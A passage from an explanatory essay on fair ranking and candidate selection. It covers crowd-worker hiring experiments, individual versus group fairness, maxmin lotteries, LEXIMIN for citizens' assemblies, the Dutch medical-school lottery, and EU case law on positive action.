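All four arguments assume that a higher place matters, and three of them depend on what happens after someone has read the list. LinkedIn's own test counted messages, not hires. Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, came closer to measuring hiring with an experiment in which 1,079 American crowd workers acted as employers.

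The researchers took three lists of ten people from TaskRabbit, a marketplace for odd jobs. Each list had seven men and three women, with most of the women in the lower half. Each participant saw all three lists, one for each of three jobs, and picked four people in order of preference. Some participants saw the lists in TaskRabbit's order, some in a random order, and some in an order produced by LinkedIn's rule with a target of 42 percent women. LinkedIn's rule put the women second, fourth and sixth.

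| Job | Women among first choices, TaskRabbit's order | Women among first choices, LinkedIn's rule | Women among all four choices, TaskRabbit's order | Women among all four choices, LinkedIn's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving assistance | 10.3% | 27.7% | 23.3% | 28.5% |
| Event staffing | 15.6% | 28.7% | 29.9% | 32.4% |
| Shopping | 20.7% | 27.8% | 28.5% | 32.9% |

Re-ranking brought women's share of first choices close to 30 percent, their share of the list. It had much less effect on who was among the four candidates chosen, so it would matter most to an employer filling a single post. The random order ignored gender but still produced between half and two thirds of the gain in first choices, with women at 22 to 25 percent. In one of the lists, all ten of TaskRabbit's scores lay between 0.83 and 0.87. When scores are this close, individual fairness also favours shuffling.

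Employers' preferences still mattered. With records and rank held constant, participants were less likely to choose women for moving assistance than for event staffing. Sühr and colleagues conclude that such preferences dampen the effect of fair ranking. But women gained the most first choices in moving assistance, where they started lowest. The figures fit the narrower conclusion that women remained less popular for that job across the four choices, even after re-ranking.

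The researchers also swapped the genders, so that three men competed with seven women who had the men's former records. Averaged over all three orders, participants picked 1.16 of these men for moving assistance, compared with 1.06 women when women were the minority. For event staffing, they picked 1.06 men, compared with 1.24 women when women were the minority. The same records and places led to different results depending on whether people associate the job with men.

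In exploratory comparisons by Sühr and colleagues, re-ranking also seemed to work better when the women's records resembled the men's. On a list where hardly anyone had completed a task, it raised women's share of the four choices for moving assistance from 11.9 to 21.6 percent. On a list where the men had completed far more tasks, the share rose only from 16.5 to 18.4 percent. On the list where the women's records were at least as good, participants already chose women often, and for event staffing their share fell slightly, from 49.2 to 46.9 percent.

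In a sample of participants' written comments, about 12 percent said they had tried to balance the genders, and 35 percent said they wanted to treat similar people alike regardless of gender. A few favoured one gender for one job and made up for it in another. An earlier experiment by Peng and colleagues (2019), which did not use rankings, also found that showing more members of a group sometimes corrected a skewed choice but left biases about certain jobs in place.

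The participants earned less than a dollar each and made no real hires. They also saw all ten candidates on one page, whereas many recruiters never reach the bottom of a list, so position could matter more in real hiring than it did here. But participants knew little about each candidate beyond a name, a gender and three figures. An employer who reads full applications and holds interviews has more chances to override the ranking.

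## Whether the conflict is one of principle

Under the employer's prefix quota, u5 ranks three places below a woman with a lower score. He can appeal to individual fairness, and the employer can answer that women are half of the applicants. Binns argues that the two sides disagree about why the women's scores are lower, not about principle. Once they settled that question, a measure of either individual or group fairness could express the answer.

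### Consistency, luck and individual justice

The principle of consistency, or treating like cases alike, seems to belong to individual fairness. Binns points out that any fixed rule, including one that adds points for women, is consistent in the sense that it gives the same result for the same input. u5 has to mean that people who are alike in the ways that matter get different results. But consistency alone doesn't determine which ways matter, as the emptiness objection showed. Someone who thinks a woman's score means something different from a man's can accept a quota as consistent.

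A measure of similarity between individuals can include egalitarian concerns, although these seem to belong with group fairness. Binns mainly has luck egalitarianism in mind, the view that people should not be worse off because of circumstances they couldn't control. Suppose two applicants get the same exam mark, but one of them took the exam in her second language. A university may correct for luck, without setting a target for any group, by counting her as better qualified, since she probably knows more or worked harder.

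u5 might reply that he has a right to be judged as himself and not as a man. Binns calls this individual justice and traces it to another remark of Aristotle's, that some matters can't be settled rightly in general terms. Taken seriously, it rules out automated scoring altogether. If software learned to score CVs from the careers of earlier employees, u5's 0.73 reflects how people with similar records did before him. Another applicant with the same record would also get 0.73, whatever else set the two apart. An individually fair ranking therefore still judges people as members of a group, made up of everyone with the same features. Somebody who wants individual justice should want a person who can consider facts that the software ignores.

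This removes one objection to quotas, but it doesn't show that all generalisations are equally good. The employer can still learn much more about u5's work from his record than from his gender.

### 1500 points and 1600 points

Binns illustrates his view with a college that uses a model to choose among applicants from two groups, A and B. Members of A have lower scores on the SAT, an American admissions test, and graduate less often. Suppose the college concludes that members of A face more obstacles before and after admission, and that these obstacles lower their SAT scores by an average of 100 points. An applicant from A with 1500 points then counts as similar to an applicant from B with 1600, and individual fairness requires the college to treat them alike.

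If the college thinks such obstacles explain the whole difference between the groups, it could instead require equal admission rates. Under either method, an applicant from B with 1550 points may lose a place to one from A with 1500. The applicant from B has a complaint only if he can show the adjustment is wrong.

Now suppose the college concludes that members of B do better because they spend more time on their applications and study harder. A gap between scores of 1500 and 1600 then counts as 100 points, whichever groups the applicants belong to. The college can still use a group measure, such as equal calibration, which requires a predicted chance of graduating to mean the same in both groups. If the model gives some applicants a 70 percent chance, about 70 percent of those from each group should graduate. A model can satisfy this and still favour far more applicants from B.

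| Why the groups differ | Individual measure | Group measure |
|---|---|---|
| Unjust obstacles | Similarity of adjusted scores | Equal admission rates |
| Personal choices | Similarity of raw scores | Equal calibration |

The familiar conflict between equal admission rates and similar treatment of people with similar raw scores arises because the two measures depend on different explanations of the gap in scores between groups. Equal calibration conflicts with similar treatment of people with similar adjusted scores for the same reason, but in that case the group measure leaves the scores unadjusted.

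However, two measures in the same row can also disagree. If the groups' averages are 150 points apart and obstacles account for 100, B is still 50 points ahead after the adjustment, so the college will usually admit more of its members. Equal calibration also doesn't guarantee that people with the same score fare alike. *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory* (Yeom and Tschantz, 2018) proves that the closely related standard of predictive parity allows a model whose results follow group membership almost exactly. Agreeing on the cause of a gap therefore narrows the choice of measure but doesn't settle it.

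### Face value and equal groups

Binns builds on a distinction that Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian draw in *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (2016). They separate the qualities a decision-maker cares about, such as ability or perseverance, from the measurements available, such as test scores. Nobody can observe the qualities directly, so every method relies on an assumption about how the measurements relate to them.

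One assumption, "what you see is what you get", takes the measurements at face value. It holds that for every pair of people,

|real distance − measured distance| ≤ ε,

where ε is a small number such as 0.01. u5 and u6, whose scores are 0.01 apart, would then really be between 0 and 0.02 apart.

The other assumption, "we're all equal", is that the groups have nearly the same distribution of the real qualities. If so, nearly all of the 0.14 gap between the men's and women's average scores comes from measurement. As an example of biased measurement, Friedler and colleagues cite research that found the SAT's verbal questions work differently for African American students.

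*On the (Im)possibility of Fairness* (2016) proves that treating people with similar scores similarly is fair to individuals if the scores can be taken at face value, and that giving groups similar results avoids discrimination if the groups are equal. It also argues that each method fails under the other's assumption. The survey *Fairness in Ranking* (2021) uses the same two assumptions to classify ranking methods.

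If the groups are equal in merit, correcting the women's scores entitles them to half of the exposure by merit, which is also their share by headcount. This division is unfair to u5 if the original scores are taken at face value, but equity of attention requires it on the corrected scores. In this case, Binns is right that individual and group fairness don't conflict.

The assumptions don't cover every possibility. Binns notes that a group with lower scores might actually be better qualified, in which case even half of the exposure would be too little. Each assumption may also be partly true.

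### When the gap has several causes

Biased measurement can exaggerate a real difference between groups. Treating the scores as accurate then preserves that bias, but Friedler and colleagues show that giving the groups equal results also discriminates, in this case against the better-qualified group.

Yeom and Tschantz think that neither assumption is likely to hold in practice. They let α be the fraction of the measured gap that is real, from 0 if the groups are equal to 1 if the whole gap is real. Their test is

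gap in the model's results ≤ α × gap in the measurements.

Suppose an employer's records describe 60 percent of men and 40 percent of women as good workers, and half of this gap is real. The real half justifies a model recommending men at a rate up to 10 percentage points higher than women. If the employer wrongly insists on equal rates, at least 5 percent of the recommendations will be mistaken, counting both genders equally. If the employer wrongly treats the whole gap as real, a model can pass the fairness test while favouring men by 20 points, twice the justified difference.

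If the error is the same for every woman, u6 should rank above u5 when error explains more than 7 percent of the gap between the averages, and above u4 when it explains more than 63 percent. Someone who puts the figure at 10 percent and someone who puts it at 60 percent would therefore both rank her fifth of the eight applicants.

Obstacles may also affect members of the same group differently. If they lowered the scores of half of A's applicants by 200 points and didn't affect the rest, the average loss is still 100. Adding 100 points to the score of every applicant in A then gives half of them too little and the other half too much.

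This is a dispute about facts, but it may never be settled, because the real gap is usually impossible to measure. The employer then has to decide whether to risk wrongly leaving the scores alone, which harms u6, or wrongly correcting them, which harms u5. That choice depends on values, but someone who cared only about treating equally good applicants alike would also have to make it, so it isn't a conflict between individual and group fairness.

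### When the scores are accurate but the schooling was unjust

Suppose instead that everyone agrees that the scores perfectly predict how well each applicant would do the job, and that the women's scores are lower only because they went to worse schools. Friedler and colleagues treat this as another reading of "we're all equal", in which the groups do differ but the decision-maker should act as if they didn't, because the cause was outside the applicants' control. They note that the mathematics is the same on both readings.

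Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, argue that the two readings need separate moral assessment. They distinguish measurement bias, which makes equally able people look unequal, from "life's bias", which leaves people born with equal potential unequal in ability. In an example from Binns, a bank's records show women repaying loans less reliably than men. This would be measurement bias if clerks gave men more time to pay, and life's bias if women more often had to repay while raising children alone.

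The strength of u5's complaint depends on why u6 scored lower. If measurement bias lowered her score, she may be the better candidate, in which case his complaint rests on a mistake. But if worse schooling made her less able, he would do the job slightly better, and the employer cannot answer him with any further fact about the scores. The employer would have to argue that a person's claim depends on what they could have done after fair schooling. Anyone who thinks that claims depend on present ability will reject this argument, so in this case the conflict is one of principle.

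People who agree that undeserved disadvantages matter can still disagree about which ones should be corrected. As Hertweck and colleagues explain, luck egalitarians object even to inequalities that come from inborn talent. The philosopher John Rawls accepted such inequalities, provided that social class does not influence them and that society's institutions do as much as possible for its worst-off members. On another view, reading bedtime stories to children gives them no unjust advantage, even if some cultures do it more than others. Each view would require a different correction to the same scores.

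Deciding that a gap is unjust may not be enough either. Hertweck and colleagues reject, as a general rule, the idea that groups should get equal results if and only if injustice or measurement error explains the difference in their qualifications. One reason for doubt is that other people may depend on the work. If the eight had applied to inspect bridges, everyone who crosses a bridge would have an interest in their present ability, regardless of how they acquired it.

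Binns is still right that this conflict is not between individuals and groups. It would also arise between two men if u5 had gone to a bad school and u4 to a good one.

### When representation is for the viewers

Both explanations that Binns considers concern the cause of the gap, but the argument from viewers' beliefs doesn't depend on the cause. Suppose the scores are accurate and women score lower entirely because of free choices. Under Binns's table, the employer then has no reason to adjust anything. But if women hold half of the jobs in the occupation, a list with one woman in the first four places could still mislead the people who see it.

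One could try to build this aim into the measure of similarity. Dworkin held that what counts as merit depends on the purpose, so if the purpose is to inform viewers, being a woman could count as merit. That is plausible for an image search, where the people pictured have no claim to a high rank.

A distance between u5 and u6 that the employer fixes in advance works badly for a shortlist, because u6's effect on the viewers' picture depends on who else is near the top. She makes the picture more accurate if only one of the first four is a woman, but less accurate if two already are. To pursue this aim, the employer needs a measure of the whole list.

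The prefix quota also takes away 14 percent of u5's exposure. If its only purpose is to inform viewers, neither his claim nor u6's is a reason for him to lose it. This is another real conflict of principle, but between fairness to the candidates and a benefit to other people. In Broome's terms, a large enough benefit could outweigh the unfairness without removing it. The same is true of the integration argument where it is based on what democracy needs and not on what u6 is owed.

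### Two meanings of "similar"

Benítez-Peña and colleagues take the opposite view in their 2026 review, writing that the incompatibilities between individual and group fairness are "not merely technical artifacts" and reflect deeper disagreements about which should have priority. The formal results are sound, but they depend on what counts as similar. The review defines similarity by features other than group membership. It describes one version of individual fairness in which a person's prediction must stay nearly the same if only their group changes. An applicant with 1500 points must then get nearly the same result in group A as in group B. The score adjustment Binns proposes is meant to break this rule, because 1500 points count as 1600 only in group A.

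The two sides therefore define similarity differently. In the review, people are similar if their records are, whereas for Binns they are similar if their records would match after allowing for unjust obstacles. He accepts that equal admission rates conflict with treating similar raw scores alike. Neither the proofs nor his argument establishes whether raw or adjusted scores are the right standard, but an employer with a list to publish has to choose one. Benítez-Peña and colleagues come closer to his view in their discussion, where they report it and other work suggesting that some of the trade-offs come from biased data.

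Attempts to reconcile the two kinds of fairness can also rest on an unstated assumption that the relevant attribute is equally common in each group. Mendez and Kampik (2026), in *The AR Fairness Metamodel*, describe the two as complementary, because group fairness concerns attributes that should make no difference and individual fairness concerns those that should. In their example, three people from each of two groups apply for a loan, and two in each group have the attribute that should matter. A lender who accepts those four satisfies both demands. But if only one person in the second group had the attribute, a lender who treated equally qualified people alike could equalise the acceptance rates only by ignoring the attribute.

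## Who bears the cost of a quota, and sharing it by lottery

The employer's prefix quota gives the order u1, u2, u3, u6, u4, u7, u5, u8. Compared with score order, only the two men with the lowest scores move down, u4 by one place and u5 by two. García-Soriano and Bonchi point out that these two could accept the quota and still feel unfairly treated, because other lists would also meet it.

Under the quota, the men lose at least three places between them, whichever list is used. Women must hold two of the first four places and three of the first six, so the best places the men can have are 1, 2, 5 and 7. These add up to 15, compared with 12 in score order. On any single list, at least one man loses two or more places, but a lottery over several lists can spread the loss more evenly.

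### Maxmin fairness

García-Soriano and Bonchi take their principle from Rawls's concern for the people who are worst off. They choose a ranking by lottery, and every list in the lottery has to meet the quota. They count how many places each person gains or loses relative to score order and average this over the lottery. A lottery is maxmin-fair if nobody's average can improve without lowering the average of someone who is no better off.

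For the eight applicants, they give a lottery over four lists:

| Chance | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1/4 | u1, u4, u3, u7, u2, u6, u5, u8 |
| 1/2 | u2, u1, u3, u6, u4, u8, u5, u7 |
| 1/16 | u2, u1, u3, u7, u5, u6, u4, u8 |
| 3/16 | u5, u1, u3, u7, u2, u6, u4, u8 |

The paper prints the last two names of the second ranking the other way round, which would give u5 an average loss of 1.25 places. In the order shown here, his average place is

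7 × 1/4 + 7 × 1/2 + 5 × 1/16 + 1 × 3/16 = 5.75,

so he loses 0.75 places, as the paper intends. The other three men also lose 0.75 each. u3 is always third, and the other three women gain one place each on average.

The men hold places 1, 2, 5 and 7 in all four lists. The women's share of exposure therefore stays at 40.5 percent, as under the quota, and the lottery only determines which man gets which place.

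People who lose the same number of places can lose very different amounts of attention. u1's expected exposure falls from 1.00 to 0.72, slightly below u2's 0.73, while u5's rises from 0.39 to 0.46. Of the four men, only u1 gets less exposure than in score order.

García-Soriano and Bonchi let the user choose how to value places and don't argue for any one choice. If the employer counted exposure instead of places, each man could lose just 0.024, and u1 would still come first in at least 93 percent of draws. If all that mattered was getting one of four interviews, u1, u2 and u4 would each have a two-thirds chance. u3 would keep her interview, and u6, u7 and u8 would each have a one-third chance of the remaining one. u5 would have no chance, although he scored 0.11 more than u8, because ranking by score would not have given him an interview either, so he had nothing to lose.

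### How the program finds the lottery

The method repeats a few steps:

1. Find the highest value that a lottery can guarantee to everyone on average, including the worst-off person.
2. Identify people who cannot get more than this without pushing someone else below it, and fix their value.
3. Raise the lowest value among the remaining people as far as possible, without lowering any value already fixed.
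4. Repeat until everyone's value is fixed.

Checking every list would take too long, since even eight applicants have 13,824 lists that meet the quota. The program gives more weight to people who are doing badly and looks for the list that meets the quota and is best under those weights. With two groups, finding that list is easy. The program works down from first place, giving each place to the person with the most weight whose group still has room under the quota. It then adds the list to the lottery, adjusts the weights and repeats the search.

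The method guarantees that a higher scorer never has a worse average place than a lower scorer in the same group. Suppose u5 had a better average place than u4, who scored higher. Then u4 would have lost more relative to score order, and swapping the two in some of the draws where u5 was ahead would help u4. The lists would remain valid because both are men. A lottery that allowed such an improvement would not be maxmin-fair.

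This guarantee holds only on average, and only in the unit the user chose. All four lists break score order within a gender, and u5 comes first in 3 of every 16 draws.

García-Soriano and Bonchi tested the method on two datasets. One contained the 1,000 highest-scoring men and the 1,000 highest-scoring women in the 2009 entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology, with only four women in the top 100. The other contained the 1,000 highest scorers on the admission test for American law schools, 362 of them women. The quotas required women to hold roughly 10, 20 or 30 percent of every prefix. The researchers compared the method with the fixed list that had the smallest possible worst loss.

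| Data and quota | Worst loss of places, fixed list | Worst average loss, lottery | List quality, fixed list | Average list quality, lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian exam, 10% | 44 | 27 | 85,123 | 84,847 |
| Indian exam, 20% | 180 | 96 | 85,008 | 84,444 |
| Indian exam, 30% | 358 | 186 | 84,807 | 84,062 |
| Law schools, 10% | 1 | 0.9 | 31,380 | 31,379 |
| Law schools, 20% | 2 | 1.0 | 31,380 | 31,379 |
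| Law schools, 30% | 10 | 5.5 | 31,380 | 31,379 |

The lottery roughly halved the worst loss under the strictest quota in both datasets. In the Indian data, it also reduced the gap between the biggest gain and the biggest loss from 1,192 places to 373.

The loss of quality is below 1 percent throughout, which the researchers call negligible, but they measured quality over the whole list. In a list of 2,000 people, the first ten places have only about 2 percent of the total exposure, so a much weaker top ten would hardly change the figure. An employer who reads only the first ten applications could see a considerably larger loss.

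### Inequality between and within groups

A quota can make groups more equal while making their members less equal. In 2018, Speicher and colleagues proposed measuring unfairness with indices that economists use for income inequality, some of which split exactly into a part between groups and a part within them. One such index is

inequality = Σ (bᵢ − μ)² / (2nμ²),

where bᵢ is what person i receives divided by what they are due, μ is the average of these ratios, and n is the number of people. Replacing each person's ratio with their group's average gives the part between groups. The rest is inequality within groups.

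The table shows this index for the eight applicants, assuming each person is due exposure in proportion to their score. All values are multiplied by 1,000.

| Rule | Between men and women | Within each gender | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score order | 9.9 | 28.7 | 39 |
| Prefix quota | 3.7 | 36.5 | 40 |
| Lottery for equal average exposure | 2.6 | 40.8 | 43 |
| Maxmin lottery over four lists | 4.5 | 6.5 | 11 |

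The quota removes more than half of the inequality between men and women, but inequality within the genders grows by slightly more, so total inequality rises. Speicher and colleagues warned that reducing only the inequality between groups could raise the total. The maxmin lottery keeps most of the quota's reduction in inequality between the genders and removes most of the inequality within them.

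However, the figures for the two lotteries use expected exposure, so they reflect people's chances before the draw (ex ante). Judged by the list that is drawn (ex post), the maxmin lottery does worse than the quota. Its four lists have totals between 46 and 105, all above the quota's 40, and the total is highest when u5 comes first.

A lottery can also be fair to groups on average (ex ante) but not in every draw (ex post), as with the lottery for equal average exposure. *Sampling Individually-Fair Rankings that are Always Group Fair* (2023) seeks the most useful lottery that is fair to individuals on average and to groups in every draw. *Sampling Ex-Post Group-Fair Rankings* (2022) also allows only lists that meet the quotas, but it can work from an order of candidates without scores. The maxmin lottery likewise meets the quota in every list but achieves equal sharing only on average.

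### Whether a chance answers the complaint

In 44 percent of draws, u2 comes fifth despite his score of 0.93, with u4 or u5 ahead of him. They are men too, so the quota isn't the reason, and the employer can only tell him that he had a fair chance.

Vredenburgh (2025), in *Fairness and randomness in decision-making*, gives three reasons why a chance might matter to someone who loses. The chance may itself be a benefit, the procedure may treat people equally, or the procedure may express that nobody is a favourite. The first reason is the weakest. Vredenburgh reports the philosopher Tim Henning's objection that a chance is worth having only because it may bring the good itself, and after the draw u2 has nothing left of that chance. Vredenburgh leans towards the second, which doesn't depend on the loser still having something of value.

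She develops John Broome's idea that people have a serious complaint if it was "never on the cards" that they would win. In her example, a patient with moderate kidney disease never gets a transplant because every hospital gives priority to severe cases. One refusal may be acceptable, but the patient faces the same refusal everywhere, under a standard that could reasonably have been different.

This argument helps u5 more if many employers use the same software. Under the fixed quota list, he comes seventh every time. If ten employers each drew their own list from the lottery, he would have an 87 percent chance of coming first on at least one of them. Averages also matter more to him in that case, as they do when attention adds up over many rankings.

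Many philosophers think that lotteries should only break ties. Vredenburgh cites a case from Brad Hooker in which one person needs a medicine to save their life and another needs it to save a little finger. Giving the second person even a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting the medicine seems wrong. She replies that such intuitions are strongest for a single decision and weaken when the same people lose repeatedly. She also accepts that people who have met an institution's published criteria have stronger claims, and so should have better chances.

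The maxmin lottery doesn't follow her rule that chances should be proportional to claims. It equalises losses relative to score order, which assumes that everyone was owed their place in that order. This assumption doesn't fit a quota that corrects women's understated scores, because u5 was never entitled to fifth place and so u1 has no loss to share. It fits better if the quota serves integration or gives viewers a truer picture. In that case u5 has no more reason than u1 to bear the loss, and sharing it makes sense in the way that paying for public goods through taxes does.

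A smaller lottery would avoid placing u2 behind u5. Suppose u1, u2 and u3 keep the first three places, and u4 and u5 draw for fifth and seventh, with u4 getting fifth place three times in four. Then u4 and u5 each lose 1.5 places on average. The two lowest-scoring men still bear the whole loss, but the lottery only swaps people whose scores are 0.08 apart.

An employer can make any lottery easy to check. García-Soriano and Bonchi suggest publishing the lists and their probabilities, so that everyone can verify their average place, and then holding the draw in public.

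### The Dutch medical school lottery

Ten Cate, in *Rationales for a Lottery Among the Qualified to Select Medical Trainees*, describes the weighted lottery that the Netherlands introduced for medical school in 1972. Students with outstanding exam results were three times as likely to be admitted as those who had barely passed, and people who lost could enter again in the next two years. The public was generally satisfied until 1996, when an outstanding student lost for the third time and appealed.

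Tes reported in *Lottery costs top medical student university place* that a 17-year-old with an average of 9.6 out of 10 had lost out in the lottery, when 6,072 applicants were competing for 1,750 places. Such results were bound to happen, because if the best students had a 60 percent chance each year, about 6 percent of them would still lose three times in a row. A later version of the lottery guaranteed a place to everyone with an average of at least 8, according to *Selection and lottery in medical school admissions*. From 2017, the law prohibited medical schools from using a lottery.

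Parliament voted in 2020 to lift the ban on lotteries, with effect from 2023. Erasmus Magazine's *Indirect discrimination?* reports that three of the eight medical programmes now admit all their students by lottery, with no advantage for higher grades. A fourth fills 80 percent of its places that way. The vice-dean at Groningen, which returned to a lottery in 2025, said the change had met little or no resistance.

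One motive for using a lottery was that selection had favoured certain groups. *Investigating the support for equitable admissions policies in health professions education* found that, under full selection, the odds of admission were 27 percent higher for applicants with a parent in a health profession and 28 percent higher for applicants from the wealthiest tenth of households. A lottery with equal chances admits each group, on average, in proportion to its share of the applicants, without a quota.

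The public anger of 1996 shows that a fair chance does not satisfy everyone, even when better candidates have better odds. The return of the lottery suggests that people accept it more readily once they doubt that selection identifies the better candidates. Ten Cate finds mixed evidence on whether selected students do better in medical school than those admitted by lottery, and no reported difference after graduation. An employer with a good measure of performance would have a weaker case for a lottery.

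### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly is a panel of ordinary people who discuss a public question and recommend policy. Organisers invite thousands of people at random and then draw the panel from those who volunteer. Like the employer, they have to meet quotas while treating individuals fairly, but they have no scores to consider, so in principle every volunteer should have the same chance of being chosen.

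Because some groups volunteer more than others, quotas give volunteers unequal chances of selection. Suppose 70 of 100 volunteers are graduates, and a panel of ten must have five graduates and five non-graduates. Each graduate then has a 7 percent chance of selection, and each non-graduate has a 17 percent chance. With several overlapping quotas, the differences can be much larger.

Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies*, developed LEXIMIN, a method that applies the maxmin principle to chances of selection. It makes the lowest chance as high as the quotas allow, then the second lowest, and so on. They used data from ten real panels to compare it with the earlier method of the Sortition Foundation, a British organiser of assemblies.

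One panel had 312 volunteers for 35 places, so an equal lottery without quotas would have given each an 11.2 percent chance. The older method gave at least one volunteer a chance of no more than 0.32 percent, while LEXIMIN gave everyone at least 6.7 percent. Across the ten panels, the lowest chance under LEXIMIN was between 26 and 65 percent of the chance in an equal lottery, while the older method left someone with a chance close to zero on nearly all of them. The quotas allowed far more equal chances than the older method gave, so the method caused much of that exclusion.

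In the median panel, the older method had given 46 percent of volunteers a lower chance of selection than LEXIMIN gave anyone. By June 2021, the Sortition Foundation had used LEXIMIN for more than 40 panels.

*Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) explains that LEXIMIN, which raises the lowest chances of selection, does not limit how high the highest chances become. Because volunteers report their own characteristics, someone can greatly increase their chance of selection by misreporting them. The opposite rule, which keeps the highest chance as low as possible, often leaves many people with no chance.

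LEXIMIN can also make one person's selection depend on another's, because its lottery uses only a few of the possible panels. *Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) proposes giving every panel that meets the quotas the same probability. This is equivalent to drawing whole panels at random until one meets the quotas. The paper's faster algorithm worked on 78 of 86 real selection problems. It gave people less equal chances than LEXIMIN, so the paper also offers a version that lets organisers fix each person's chance first.

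The maxmin lottery for the eight applicants has the same weakness, since u4 always comes seventh when u5 comes first. But drawing evenly from all 13,824 valid lists would give every applicant an average place of 4.5, regardless of score. That would suit volunteers with equal claims better than job applicants. A volunteer who loses the draw also has a weaker complaint than u2, because nobody with a lower score took the volunteer's seat.

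### Several quotas at once

A single quota need not change the order within a group, because the employer can always take the group's best members. This isn't true when people belong to several groups with quotas. In *Balanced Ranking with Diversity Constraints*, Yang, Gkatzelis and Stoyanovich (2019) give an example with twelve candidates for a committee of four, which must include two men, two women and at least one person of each race.

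| | White | Black | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | A 99, B 98 | E 91, F 91 | I 87, J 87 |
| Women | C 96, D 95 | G 90, H 89 | K 86, L 83 |

The committee with the highest total score is {A, B, G, K}, with 373 points. It includes the best two men and the best two white candidates. But it leaves out the two highest-scoring women, and the Black and Asian members both scored less than the men of their own race.

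In-group fairness requires that the members chosen from each group be its highest scorers. No committee can satisfy this for every group here. The best Asian and Black candidates are all men. Choosing one of each would fill both men's seats and leave out A and B, who scored higher than any other man.

A different committee, {A, C, E, K}, spreads the unfairness more evenly. Its total score is 372, one point less, and it includes the highest-scoring man, the highest-scoring woman, and a top scorer from both the white and the Black candidates. B now bears some of the unfairness, because he loses his seat despite scoring 98.

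How much this helps depends on the measure. One of the paper's measures divides the lowest score accepted from a group by the highest score rejected from it. For women, it rises only from 86/96, or 0.90, to 86/95, or 0.91, because K still gets in ahead of D. The other measure takes each chosen member of a group and adds up the scores of all chosen members who scored at least as high as that person. It divides this sum by the total for everyone in the group who scored at least that high, chosen or not, and uses the lowest result. For women, it rises from 0.32 to 0.40 because C now has a seat.

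The same problem arises in the earlier variant where u4, u5, u7 and u8 are Black, if the employer wants two women and two Black applicants among the four people interviewed. The highest-scoring set that meets both quotas is u1, u3, u4 and u7. u2 loses his interview despite having the second-highest score. u7 gets one ahead of a higher-scoring woman, u6, and a higher-scoring Black applicant, u5, because u7 counts towards both quotas.

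Yang and colleagues found this effect in an American survey of health care use, where the score was a person's number of medical visits. They selected between 20 and 100 of 5,110 people, with quotas for eight racial groups and two age groups. The young and American Indian groups fared worst on in-group fairness. Choosing one young American Indian counted toward two quotas, which freed a place for someone with a high score. On both measures, some groups scored below 0.1 out of 1.

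The researchers then raised the in-group fairness of the worst-treated group as far as possible, then that of the next worst, as LEXIMIN does with chances. The quotas had already lowered the total score by 28 to 34 percent, and this correction lowered it by another 1 to 7 percent. In a second test, with 51 computer science departments, the quotas lowered the score by 11 to 20 percent and the correction by up to 9 percent. The correction also made some groups worse off, including the white group in the health survey when the selection was large.

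## Where the law draws the line

The law may allow an employer to use gender to decide between u5, who scored 0.73, and u6, who scored 0.72, depending on the country, who already works for the employer, and how the employer makes the decision. The table gives likely answers for four ways of departing from score order, assuming that women are under-represented in the workforce. These answers are inferences, since most of the rules were written for appointments and promotions, not for ranked lists.

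| Step | European Union | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin between u5 and u6 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Prefer u6 after comparing the two individually | Allowed if national law provides for it | Allowed | Only under a valid affirmative action plan, if at all |
| Program software always to prefer the woman among near-equals | Not allowed | Not allowed | Not allowed |
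| Follow the prefix quota | Not allowed | Not allowed | Not allowed |

The quota fails everywhere because it ranks u6 above u4 and u7 above u5. In both pairs the man scored 0.09 more.

### Preference between equals in the European Union

EU law forbids sex discrimination in employment but lets member states help whichever sex is under-represented. Three rulings between 1995 and 2000 established how far that help can go.

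In *Kalanke v Bremen* (1995), the European Court of Justice ruled that EU law did not allow an automatic preference for women, even between equally qualified candidates. Eckhard Kalanke and Heike Glißmann both worked for Bremen's parks department and applied for the same post as section manager. A conciliation board found them equally qualified and chose Glißmann, because Bremen's law gave women priority between equals wherever they made up less than half of the staff in a pay bracket. The court said that a state may remove obstacles that women face, but that "absolute and unconditional priority" replaces equal opportunities with equal results.

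Two years later, in *Marschall v Land Nordrhein-Westfalen* (1997), the European Court of Justice accepted a rule that differed mainly by one clause. A male teacher had lost a promotion to an equally qualified woman. The state's law gave women priority in such cases unless reasons specific to an individual man tilted the balance in his favour. The court observed that employers tend to promote men over equally qualified women because of stereotypes, such as the fear that women will interrupt their careers. Equal qualifications therefore don't give a woman equal chances, and a preference can offset this. But the employer has to assess every candidate individually, and a man must still be able to get the promotion. The reasons for choosing him can't discriminate against women.

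This is an argument for correcting bias, but in the final choice rather than in the scores. If managers would otherwise break most ties in favour of men, a preference for women counteracts that. A coin toss would also remove the managers' bias, without favouring anyone.

The last of the three cases dealt with candidates who were not equally qualified. Sweden had created 30 professorships to bring more women into senior academic posts. Universities had to prefer a sufficiently qualified woman to a better-qualified man if no woman would otherwise be appointed, unless the gap in qualifications was so great that choosing her would breach the "requirement of objectivity". The selection board for one of these chairs, in hydrospheric science at Göteborg, ranked a woman first, but she withdrew. The rector then appointed Elisabet Fogelqvist, whom the board had ranked third, over Leif Anderson, whom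 it had ranked second. Most board members thought the difference between the two was considerable.

In *Abrahamsson and Anderson* (2000), the European Court of Justice rejected the Swedish rule. The objectivity requirement set no precise limit on the gap between candidates' qualifications, so the choice among qualified candidates was ultimately based on sex. The court rejected the rule even though it covered only a limited number of posts. However, it accepted a preference between candidates of "equivalent or substantially equivalent merits", again on condition that the employer assesses every candidate's individual situation.

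The word "substantially" matters for u5 and u6 because their scores are not exactly equal. The court gave no number, but a gap of 0.01 could well count as substantially equivalent, because with measurement error u5 is only slightly more likely than u6 to be the better candidate. u4 is very probably better than u6, so an employer would struggle to call those two equivalent, even if they fell in the same score band.

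The employer can also change the scoring criteria. The European Court of Justice confirmed that employers may decide not to count part-time work, leave, or delays in training against candidates who were looking after children or other dependants. Such criteria tend to favour women but also apply to men, and they must be transparent and open to review. If u6 had lost 0.02 because of a career break to look after a child, removing that penalty would put her above u5 without any preference for women. This comes closer to correcting for a known obstacle than a bonus for every woman would.

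### The rule for company boards

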